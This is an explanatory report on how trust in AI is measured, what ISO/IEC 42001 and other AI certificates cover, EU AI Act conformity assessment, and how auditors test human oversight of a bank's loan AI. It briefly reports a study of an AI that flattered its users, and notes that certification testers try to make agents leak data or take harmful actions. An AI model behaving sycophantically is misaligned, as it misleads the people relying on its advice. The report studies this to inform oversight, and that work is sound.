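*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, reports the largest recent international survey of trust in AI. KPMG helped to fund the survey, and the university team ran it independently. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, the team surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online. They randomly assigned each person one type of AI to consider: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI in general. The main question was "How willing are you to trust AI?", with the assigned type in place of "AI".

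| | All countries | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 46% | 39% | 57% |
| See AI as trustworthy | 58% | 52% | 69% |
| Accept its use at least moderately | 72% | 65% | 84% |

Using different rows of the same survey, a company could correctly report that most people see AI as trustworthy, and a critic could correctly reply that most people are not willing to trust it. People had more faith in AI's technical ability (65%) than in its safety and ethics (52%). Healthcare was the most trusted use, at 52%.

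In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share willing to rely on it fell from 52% to 43%. Worry rose from 49% to 62%. The two surveys used separate samples, so they show a change in public opinion but not how any individual's view changed.

Surveys published in 2026 used different questions, so they do not update these figures. Stanford HAI reports that 59% of people worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products in 2025, up from 55% a year earlier, while 52% said the products made them nervous. In the United States, Gallup (2026) found that 27% of people trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Gallup's 2026 World Poll may allow better international comparisons. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that the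 poll covers more than 140 countries and is meant to fill a gap in standardised global data. They warn that a question that makes sense in one country may confuse people in another.

### Behaviour

Researchers can also measure trust by watching what people do. In one common design, a radiologist reads a scan, sees an AI tool's reading and may then revise the diagnosis. The switch ratio is the share of disagreements in which the radiologist changes to the tool's answer. The test is useful only if some of the tool's readings are wrong and the researcher knows which. Otherwise, a radiologist who checks every reading carefully would look the same as one who accepts them all without thinking.

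People can rely on an AI system without trusting it. A radiologist who is behind schedule, for example, may accept its reading without believing it. Scharowski and colleagues argue that a study which records only behaviour does not really measure trust. The radiologist's behaviour, though, affects patients more than the radiologist's trust does.

People's stated trust in AI only loosely predicts how they use it. Gillespie and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more also used it more (correlation 0.48). Yet between 2022 and 2024, trust fell in the 17 countries while the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. Two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, although their trust in AI was about as low as the general public's. More than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. These figures are self-reported and could be too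 low, because careless users may not remember how often they skipped a check.

A similar mismatch appears between countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across the 37 countries in a Gallup survey, but that worry is high in the West. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future.

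### Qualities of the system or company

Trustworthiness needs a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the tool, such as the share of confirmed tumours that the X-ray tool detects. Validating that measure requires running the tool on scans whose diagnosis is already certain, from patients like those the hospital treats, and stating the margin of error.

Surveys that appear to measure trustworthiness sometimes measure beliefs about it. When 58% of people call AI systems trustworthy, the figure measures public opinion of the systems. Surveys of trust in companies also measure opinion. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) describes how the polling company Morning Consult asks people whether they trust an AI brand "to do the right thing", with answers ranging from "a lot" to "not at all". These answers are a good measure of a brand's reputation, which may rest on the company's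 conduct, its advertising or a single news story.

### Calibration

Trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness, so that people rely on the system heavily where it is right and seldom where it is wrong.

Suppose two groups of radiologists each use the X-ray tool on the same 100 scans. The tool reads 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. Each reading is either "tumour" or "no tumour", so a radiologist who overrules the tool is right only when the tool is wrong.

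| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Followed the tool when it was right (80 scans) | 64 | 76 |
| Followed the tool when it was wrong (20 scans) | 16 | 4 |
| Followed the tool in total | 80 | 80 |
| Final diagnoses that were correct | 68 | 92 |

Group A followed the tool 80% of the time whether it was right or wrong, while Group B followed 95% of its correct readings and 20% of its incorrect ones. Group B did better than the tool alone, which would have scored 80, and Group A did worse. Neither a questionnaire nor a simple count of how often each group followed the tool would show this difference.

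If an advertising campaign then persuaded everyone to accept every reading, both groups would score 80. Group A would improve, because it had been overruling the tool at random. Group B would lose 12 correct diagnoses, even though its trust rating had presumably gone up and the tool had not changed.

### Rating the evidence instead of the trust

*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to give users some of the information they need to tell an AI system's good outputs from its bad ones. The model, from Sandia National Laboratories, Los Alamos National Laboratory and Virginia Tech, rates what people know about a system for one particular task. It has five dimensions, each with four levels, from "not addressed" to "comprehensive". A system reaches a level only if it meets every requirement for it, and the model does not combine the dimensions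 into a total.

For the dimension on performance, the X-ray tool's rating would depend on what tests existed:

- Level 1: nobody knows how well the tool performs.
- Level 2: somebody has measured it on a similar task, for instance on scans from other hospitals.
- Level 3: somebody has tested it systematically on this hospital's task and estimated at least one kind of uncertainty.
- Level 4: testing covers every relevant aspect of performance, including how well radiologists diagnose patients with the tool's help.

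As examples, Steinmetz and colleagues rate ChatGPT with GPT-4, a model now several generations old, for answering an analyst's questions about nuclear science. They also rate PhaseNet, which detects the arrival of earthquake waves in sensor data, for use on Italian earthquakes.

| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
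| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT was easy to use and did well on general science tests, but it had no systematic results on nuclear science, so it reached only level 2 for performance. PhaseNet reached level 3 because tests on Italian data showed it finds 80% of the signals, give or take five percentage points. An analyst who knows this can expect it to miss about one signal in five and decide whether to search for the rest by hand.

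The level describes how well people know the system's performance, which may be poor. A tool that missed three tumours in ten could still reach level 4 if the evidence were thorough enough. The level helps a careful user, but a buyer who takes "level 4" to mean "excellent" would be badly mistaken, and the word "maturity" makes that misreading more likely.

The model avoids one problem with scores for whole organisations, because a vendor's good and bad tools would get different ratings. To reach level 3 for bias and robustness, developers must also tell users in which conditions they should and should not use the system, which is some of the information that Group B needed. But the scorer is "an expert familiar with the AI system", who could be its developer, and Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria are subjective. They demonstrate the scoring but do not test whether people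 who see the ratings rely on AI more selectively, which is the model's main purpose.

### Do labels change trust?

Few users will read a table of ratings, and a label or certificate is a much simpler signal. People say such assurances would influence them. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 83% overall said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if various measures were in place. Agreement was 84% for monitoring the system's accuracy, 83% for following international AI standards, and lowest, at 74%, for assurance by an independent third party.

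That is still a large majority, and some respondents may not have known what third-party assurance involves. But the ranking suggests that people give little extra credit for independence, even though a company can say it monitors accuracy without letting anyone check. Respondents were also predicting how they would react to hypothetical systems, and people who say a label would reassure them may not notice it in practice.

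Experiments with labels give mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a study in which trust labels for AI increased users' trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found no effect of AI certification labels, and a 2008 study whose participants may not have understood what the labels meant.

One proposed explanation is a "tipping point". *Formal verification for robo-advisors* describes it as a level of trustworthiness below which labels raise trust and above which they add nothing. *Bridging the Communication Gap* describes a different pattern, in which labels work best on moderately trustworthy systems and lose their effect at both extremes. If the first version is right, a badge could raise trust in a poor X-ray tool but not in an excellent one. If the second is right, people would mostly ignore a badge on a very poor tool, provided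 they could tell it was poor.

The best evidence on whether people distinguish strong labels from weak ones comes from an experiment on warnings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with an AI that tended to flatter its users. Participants saw no label, a notice that they were dealing with an AI, a warning that the AI was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy. The plain notice made no detectable difference. The two warnings lowered trust in the AI's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and trust in its performance by 0.11 each. These effects are small, and those on performance fall below 0.15, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

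People could therefore tell a warning from a bland notice, but the more severe warning did not reduce their trust any further. The labels also did little to stop people from following the AI's advice. A positive certificate might work differently, since people may react more strongly to bad news than to good. Still, if readers barely respond to an extra sentence about harm, they are unlikely to notice whether a certificate covers a product or only its maker's management system. The privacy seals that websites used to display had a similar problem.

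### Can trust serve as a measure of maturity?

A measure of maturity should rise when an organisation's practices or systems improve, and stay the same when they do not. Trust does not meet the second condition. In the experiment on warnings, every group used the same sycophantic AI, but their trust in it differed. The labels in that case moved trust in the right direction, though a misleading badge could do the opposite.

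International figures also suggest that trust does not reliably follow trustworthiness. Willingness to trust AI ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria, although people in many countries use the same popular chatbots. Between 2022 and 2024, AI systems became much more capable, yet fewer people saw them as trustworthy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had learned more about the limits of AI. If so, public trust may have become better calibrated as it fell, but a company that measured its progress by trust would have recorded the decline as a setback.

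Their statistical model of what drives trust gives another reason for doubt. The strongest predictor, with a weight of 0.62, combined confidence in the institutions that develop and use AI with the belief that current safeguards are sufficient. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23 and knowledge of AI 0.11. But 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, so most people's confidence in the safeguards, or lack of it, can hardly be based on knowing the rules. The model also doesn't show whether this confidence leads to trust or follows from it, since people who already like AI may assume that somebody is regulating it properly.

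Low trust can be worth investigating. If radiologists who use an AI tool every day begin to distrust it, they may have noticed errors that the vendor has not. A company that treats their distrust as a communications problem could miss a useful warning.

Defenders of trust as evidence can reply that auditors should look at the trust of informed users rather than the public. A radiology department that has tested an AI tool on its own patients, found out where it fails and kept using it can judge it much better than a member of the public can. This is a good reply, as long as "informed" means having evidence about the system in question. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with training in AI were almost twice as likely to trust it as people without, but people would not learn from a general course on AI how often a particular tool misses tumours.

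Informed trust is most useful when the evidence has to stay private, as with patients' scans or a vendor's code. A second hospital could ask the radiology department how many patients it tested the tool on, what went wrong, and whether it now relies on the tool for every scan or only some. It should also ask the vendor which hospitals ran a trial and decided not to buy, because a list of satisfied customers leaves them out.

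## What does an AI governance certificate certify?

The second document in the vendor's folder was an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how its products perform. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, describes it in a text also titled *ISO/IEC 42001* as a practical way to manage AI risks across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

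The certificate means that an outside auditor found the vendor's management arrangements in order. The vendor decided much of what those arrangements cover and how strict they are.

### How a company meets ISO/IEC 42001

The company first sets the scope, meaning the activities and AI systems that its management system will cover. The standard, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), requires the company to consider its own circumstances and the requirements of customers, regulators and other interested parties, and to write the scope down. The scope can cover only part of the business. If it covers a single division, "organisation" means that division throughout the standard, and "top management" means the people who run it.

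Next, the company decides what level of risk it will accept. It then assesses how likely each risk is and how serious it would be for the company, individuals and society, and decides which risks to deal with first. The method must be able to produce consistent and comparable results when repeated. But ISO does not set the acceptable level of risk. One maker of X-ray tools might decide that missing more than 5% of tumours is unacceptable while another allows 15%, and both could conform to the standard.

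The company must also have a process for assessing how each AI system could affect people and society, through its intended use or foreseeable misuse. For the X-ray tool, the assessment should cover what happens if a hospital uses it on children when the vendor trained it only on scans of adults.

The company next chooses its controls. An annex to the standard lists 38, on subjects such as data quality, testing, event logs and information for users. The company works out which controls it needs, checks them against the annex to make sure it has missed nothing necessary, and adds its own where the annex falls short. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies every inclusion and exclusion. The company can exclude a control entirely or only for specific AI systems, and can justify doing so on the grounds that its risk assessment found no need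 for the control and no external rule requires it. Designated managers then approve the plan for treating the risks and accept the remaining risk.

Once the system is running, the company has to monitor it, audit it internally, review it at management level and correct failures. ISO defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a company that sets a low target and reaches it counts as effective. The standard also includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

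### How the certifier checks

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for certifying management systems of any kind. It divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mainly read documents, including the scope, the risk assessment method and the Statement of Applicability, and decide whether the company is ready for the full audit. In stage 2, they examine what the company does in practice. At the X-ray vendor, they might pick one software update from the spring and ask to see its risk assessment, test results and approval.

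If the auditors find a major nonconformity, a failure serious enough to put the system's intended results in doubt, the company must correct it before it can receive a certificate. For a minor one, the company needs only an acceptable plan to correct it, so a newly certified company may still have known minor faults. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carry out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires.

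All of these audits rely on samples. If the vendor released 40 updates in a year and skipped the tests for one of them, auditors who picked six updates at random would have a 15% chance of choosing the untested one. They are much more likely to discover a habit of skipping tests than a single lapse, although a single lapse could harm patients.

In July 2025, ISO and IEC added a standard for the certifiers themselves, ISO/IEC 42006. The UK's national standards body, in BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), links its competence criteria to the newness of the certification market. The standard, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), includes these rules:

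- Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of experience related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training.
- Together, the audit team must know every control in the annex to ISO/IEC 42001. It must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system responsible.
- The certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Nor may it carry out their internal audits, even under another name.
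- The certifier may not outsource the certification work.

One year of AI experience is not much for someone who has to judge how a company tests diagnostic software. But the team as a whole must cover the client's technical area, which for the X-ray vendor would be image recognition in healthcare. Lead auditors normally need experience of three audits of AI management systems, but until the end of 2027 they can count three information-security audits instead. So some early certificates may come from teams whose leaders know much more about auditing than about AI.

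Auditors may not see the AI system's code or data, because a client can declare such material confidential. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If not, the audit must wait until the two sides agree on access. Otherwise the audit goes ahead, and ISO does not require the certificate to mention what the client withheld.

The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on. It must also include a notice that it does not authorise product labelling, so the vendor may not put an ISO/IEC 42001 badge on the X-ray tool. ISO also treats products separately in its insurance rules. Certifiers need cover for damage that results when a client fails to meet its obligations under ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO notes is not product liability.

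### A valid certificate that leaves out the riskiest product

Suppose the X-ray vendor sells three AI products. Its office-software division makes a program that schedules appointments and another that types up doctors' dictated notes. Its clinical division makes the X-ray tool. The vendor applies to certify only the office-software division. The auditors examine that division thoroughly, find no faults and recommend a certificate with the scope "development and support of AI-based office software for healthcare providers".

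The company's name is at the top of the certificate, and the sales team attaches the certificate to every bid, including bids to supply the X-ray tool. The certifier has done nothing wrong, since the stated scope is accurate and nobody asked it to assess the clinical division. But a buyer who notices only the company's name and the number of the standard will wrongly think the certificate covers the X-ray tool.

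A narrow scope can have an innocent explanation. The vendor might have bought the clinical division last year and decided to start with the simpler division. But the riskiest product is usually the hardest to include, because it needs the most controls and gives auditors the most to criticise.

A vendor can do something similar even with the X-ray tool in scope, by excluding the control on monitoring after release for that tool alone. It might argue that hospitals operate the tool and are better placed to watch it. A good auditor would probably object, because only the vendor could notice that the tool was missing the same kind of tumour in several hospitals. If the auditor accepted the argument, the hospital would see no trace of the exclusion on the certificate except a version number.

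The hospital should therefore read the scope and also ask for the Statement of Applicability. The vendor may refuse, because ISO only requires it to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". The hospital would at least learn from a refusal how much weight to give the certificate.

### Schemes that examine something else

The vendor could have sent other kinds of evidence, which buyers often treat as interchangeable with an ISO certificate. The main schemes differ in almost every respect:

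| Scheme | Object examined | Criteria | Who checks | Evidence | Period of validity | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system, within a chosen scope | The standard, applied with the organisation's own risk thresholds | Certification body | Documents, interviews, sampled records | Three years, with yearly surveillance | How well any AI system performs |
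| SOC 2, Type 2 | A service provider's controls | Criteria for security and, optionally, four other subjects | Accounting firm | Tests of controls over a past period, often six to twelve months | No expiry date, but customers usually expect a new report each year | Whether the AI's outputs are safe or fair |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents | Requirements for security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society | Auditor approved by the scheme's owner | Documents and technical tests | One year, with tests at least every quarter | The company's other AI systems |
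| AI Verify | One AI system | Eleven principles of AI governance | The company itself, or a tester it engages | Technical tests and a checklist of processes | None; the results describe the version tested | Whether the system is good enough, as there is no pass mark |
| IEEE CertifAIEd (products) | An AI product or service | Transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy | Assessor authorised by IEEE | Documents and other evidence for each criterion | As stated on the certificate | Qualities outside the criteria, such as diagnostic accuracy |

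SOC 2, which belongs to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, is strictly an assurance report rather than a certificate, because an accounting firm gives an opinion on the controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers how effectively they operated over a period. Unlike an ISO certificate, a Type 2 report also lists the tests and their results, so the hospital might learn that the accounting firm checked 25 software updates and found two without approval.

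But the SOC 2 criteria are not specific to AI. Every report must cover security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. An X-ray tool that misses many tumours could run on well-protected servers and receive a clean report. The company also writes the system description that the accountants examine, so it can choose a convenient scope here too. Accountants can report against AI-specific criteria instead, so the buyer has to check which criteria they used.

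AIUC-1 applies to AI agents. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance against losses that agents cause. Testers try to make the agent fail, for example by leaking data, inventing facts or taking harmful actions. The link to insurance should encourage strictness, since lenient certification would eventually lead to expensive claims. But the owner also needs companies to sign up, and some will prefer an easier standard. With enough years of claims data, insurers could find out whether certified agents cause fewer losses. The other schemes in the table have no comparable way to check this.

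Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority introduced AI Verify in 2022. It combines software for testing a model's fairness, robustness and explainability with a checklist of processes. A company can run both on its own premises, so even the technical results may be first-party evidence. In 2025, the Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 outside firms that specialise in testing. The firms tested whole applications in their intended settings, not just the underlying models. The same approach would suit the radiologists, who need to know how the X-ray tool performs on their own scanners. However, each result applies only to the version and setting tested.

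The engineering association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, which assesses a named product against ethical criteria. IEEE also certifies individual professionals under the same name. A consultant with that qualification has shown knowledge of the criteria, but the qualification does not certify any product the consultant has worked on.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

All of these schemes are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be assessed before they go on the market. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must show that the system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. These cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, so the law covers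 both the product and the process behind it.

An outside check is not always necessary. The Act calls an authorised outside assessor a notified body, and whether the provider needs one depends on the type of system:

- **Most sensitive uses.** Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. In seven of them, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, the provider assesses itself. The wording of the law, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is that this procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body".
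- **Biometrics.** This is the remaining area in Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider of biometric systems can choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- **Regulated products.** Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. AI systems in this group follow the assessment procedure in the product's own law, which now also has to cover the AI requirements.

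Software that employers use to reject job applicants can therefore go on sale after only its maker has checked it. The X-ray tool faces a stricter check because EU medical-device law generally requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software of this kind. That body must also assess the provider's quality management system. It can inspect training and test data, and it must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. An independent assessor would then have access to evidence on how often the tool misses a tumour.

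The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the supporting standards and the national supervisory authorities were behind schedule.

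The amendments also clarify that systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and that the exemption covers new units of the same type and model. The X-ray vendor could launch its tool in July 2028, leave the design unchanged and sell it for years without meeting the new AI requirements, although medical-device law would still apply. This gives the vendor a reason to delay a redesign even if it would make the tool safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

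By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing laws on regulated products already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that particular AI requirements can be limited. The European Union has moved machinery out of the group that follows the procedure above and will add AI requirements to the machinery law instead. Notified bodies for other regulated products can rely on their existing status to assess AI systems if it shows that they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

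The EU has also made its AI Office responsible for some assessments of certain AI systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems built into very large online platforms. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission will assign the work to a notified body, and the provider will pay.

### The standards behind the law

The AI Act's requirements are broad, so providers need standards that define sufficient accuracy testing or human oversight. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is legally presumed to meet the essential requirements it covers, as the Commission explains in its request to the standards bodies.

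EN 18286, published in July 2026, is the first standard to support the Act. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN-CENELEC, the two European standards organisations responsible for the standard, describes it as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17 in particular. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026. But it covers quality management processes, so a provider that follows it still has to show that the system itself is accurate and robust.

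Other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft out for consultation in May 2026. This matters particularly for providers of biometric systems. To avoid a notified body, they would need to follow standards or common specifications for the other requirements as well as a quality-management standard.

The standards organisations have changed their procedure to save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the formal vote if the consultation has a positive outcome. The organisations then leave comments from the consultation for the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary. Companies get the standard sooner, but the first version may contain faults that somebody has already pointed out.

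ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, and SIST published Slovenia's national edition, *Information technology* (2026), in May 2026. A European standard becomes a harmonised standard only when the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has probably done some of the work that the AI Act requires, but it still has to go through the Act's own assessment.

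### Certifying the process or the product

The best argument for certifying processes is that AI systems change faster than anyone can repeat a thorough product test. Suppose the vendor updates the X-ray tool every month and a full trial takes ten weeks. By the time the results arrive, the hospital will be using a version two updates newer. A certificate for the tested version would be out of date, whereas a process certificate covers the vendor's procedure for testing every update. The problem is worse for systems that continue to learn after release, which ISO gives as one reason AI needs special management. Process certification is also cheaper for a company with dozens of products, because one audit can cover the procedures they share.

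A sound governance process can still approve an unsafe system. If a vendor tests a tumour-detection tool without scans from older machines, for example, the tool can pass with complete records and satisfied auditors, and still miss tumours at hospitals that use those machines. The vendor might even know about the weakness and decide that it falls within its own risk limits. ISO/IEC 42001 does not necessarily prevent the release in either case.

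Defenders of process certification can reply that auditors can challenge a weak risk assessment, and that a vendor with good monitoring should find and correct the problem. But that monitoring depends on hospitals recognising and reporting missed tumours, which may take months or years when a cancer grows slowly. An independent laboratory running a product test could also leave out the older machines, and its certificate would then be misleading about the product's performance, which the test was supposed to establish.

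The AI Act partly resolves the problem of speed. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider determined and documented the change in advance. The X-ray vendor could, for example, plan to retrain its tool each quarter on new scans, with fixed limits on what may change and a minimum detection rate for every version. The notified body would then assess the tool and the plan together. This works for changes the vendor can foresee, but not for an unplanned rebuild of the tool on a new model.

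Certifiers can also combine the two approaches in voluntary schemes. ISO (2025) confirms that certification of AI management systems can form part of a broader scheme for certifying products, and ISO/IEC 42006 lists avoiding duplicate tests as one benefit. The weight each part deserves depends on how quickly the system changes. A careful product test of a diagnostic tool with one major release a year stays useful for months, but the buyer of an AI agent that changes every week has to rely more on the developer's process, preferably one that includes a fixed set of tests for every release and gives customers the results.

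## How can an auditor tell whether human oversight works?

Human oversight means arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can question, override or stop it. The EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. It is one of the Act's hardest requirements to audit because it depends on what people notice and how they respond. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications is a useful test case. Leaseurope, the federation of European leasing companies, notes that AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The Act's oversight rules will therefore apply to them from 2 December 2027.

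### What the AI Act requires

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must allow the people who oversee it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
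- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A bank that deploys the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as part of the records that financial law already requires.

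Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or a minimum time per case. The law requires only that people can stay aware of automation bias, and a reviewer who is aware of it may still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty is hard to enforce and that its focus on providers does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. The 2026 amendments also softened a related duty, so organisations must now support the development of their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

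A European standard may fill some of the gaps. The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by DIN, Germany's national standards body, has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. It also covers overload and the review of decisions after the event. According to DIN, the public enquiry on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, so the final requirements may differ.

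### Following one claim through an audit

Suppose the bank tells its auditor that a trained person reviews every AI recommendation to refuse a loan. The auditor first has to turn this claim into a criterion by defining its terms. "Trained" could mean that the reviewer has watched a short video or has passed a test on real files. "Reviews" could mean only pressing a button. "Every" might leave out applications that the software rejects at an automatic cut-off, before it makes any recommendation.

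The auditor and the bank might agree that, before a refusal letter goes out, an employee who has passed the bank's credit-assessment test will open the applicant's file, compare it with the AI's reasons, and record a reason for agreeing or disagreeing. They should settle the wording before the auditor sees any results. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a company could justify any approach to oversight in hindsight as the best possible one.

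Next comes the design, where the auditor asks whether the control would work if everyone followed it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for an effective overseer, which can guide this step:

- **Causal power.** The reviewer can change the outcome. If reviewers may only send a note to a manager who never reads it, they have what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".
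- **Epistemic access.** The reviewer knows enough to recognise a problem and respond to it. A screen that shows a credit score but no payslips makes this very difficult.
- **Self-control.** The reviewer can stay attentive and act on a decision, which becomes harder at the end of a long and monotonous shift.
- **Fitting intentions.** The reviewer wants to prevent harm. A bonus for clearing the queue quickly works against this.

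An auditor can expose a poor design with simple arithmetic. If the AI recommends about 400 refusals a week and two reviewers each have 20 hours to check them, they have six minutes per case. That may be enough for a salaried applicant with one bank account but is probably too little for a self-employed applicant with three years of tax returns. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green of the University of Michigan, who observes that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

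To check that oversight works in practice, the auditor should start from the refusal letters and trace each one back to a review. This is harder than starting from the bank's list of completed reviews, but it can reveal refusals that nobody reviewed, which would not appear on that list. The auditor also needs to check that each reviewer had passed the test by the date of the review, and that the reason on file relates to that applicant. A phrase like "agree with system" in hundreds of files suggests that reviewers are not assessing each case individually.

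Finally, the auditor concludes whether the bank met the agreed criterion over a specific period and reports any exceptions. Even a perfect result would show only that reviews took place, not that reviewers catch mistakes. A customer or regulator who cares about wrongful refusals should therefore ask the bank for a second claim, for example that reviewers catch at least nine in ten recommendations based on a factual error.

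### Grades of evidence

The auditor can draw on five kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What the auditor does | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Reads the bank's rule on reviews | The bank has decided what should happen | Staff may not follow the rule |
| Interview | Asks reviewers how they work | Reviewers know the rule and can explain it | People may describe the rule instead of their habits |
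| Log | Traces refusal letters to records of reviews | Somebody opened the file and approved the refusal at a certain time | The reviewer may have clicked without reading |
| Independent repeat | Gives the same files to a second expert, who sees neither the AI's recommendation nor the first decision | How often two careful people reach the same decision | The second expert also makes mistakes, and few files contain an error |
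| Planted errors | Puts cases with known errors in the reviewers' queue | What share of such errors the reviewers catch | The errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

Companies often offer only the kinds of evidence near the top of this table. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. The trustSense questionnaires, in which teams rate their own qualities, belong with the interviews. So do many of the checklist items that Langer and colleagues derive from Article 14, such as whether somebody has told the overseer about automation bias.

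Logs provide stronger evidence that a proper review did not happen than that one did. If a reviewer approved a six-page file 11 seconds after opening it, the auditor can be fairly sure that the reviewer did not check it properly. Approval after six minutes is much weaker evidence of a proper review, since the reviewer might have spent five of those minutes on the phone.

The second expert in an independent repeat must not see the AI's recommendation, because it could mislead both people in the same way. When the two disagree, a third person has to decide who was right. That can be difficult with loans, since the bank will never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The auditor can avoid much of this problem by testing for errors of fact, such as income read from the wrong line, a debt counted twice or a credit record that belongs to someone else with the same name. Langer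 and colleagues point out that fairness is harder to test, because it has several definitions and no system can satisfy them all.

The bank could plant errors in copies of closed files and mix them into the normal queue, with a safeguard that stops letters from going out for these test files. Reviewers should know that such tests happen but not which cases are tests. The planted errors have to be rare, because a reviewer who finds a mistake in every fifth file will look much harder than usual.

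Langer and colleagues acknowledge that empirical tests of oversight are expensive, require people experienced in such studies and may not transfer between settings. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding tests where its results are unclear. A bank is relatively well placed to go further because it has thousands of similar cases and can test every reviewer with the same altered files.

### How many cases are enough?

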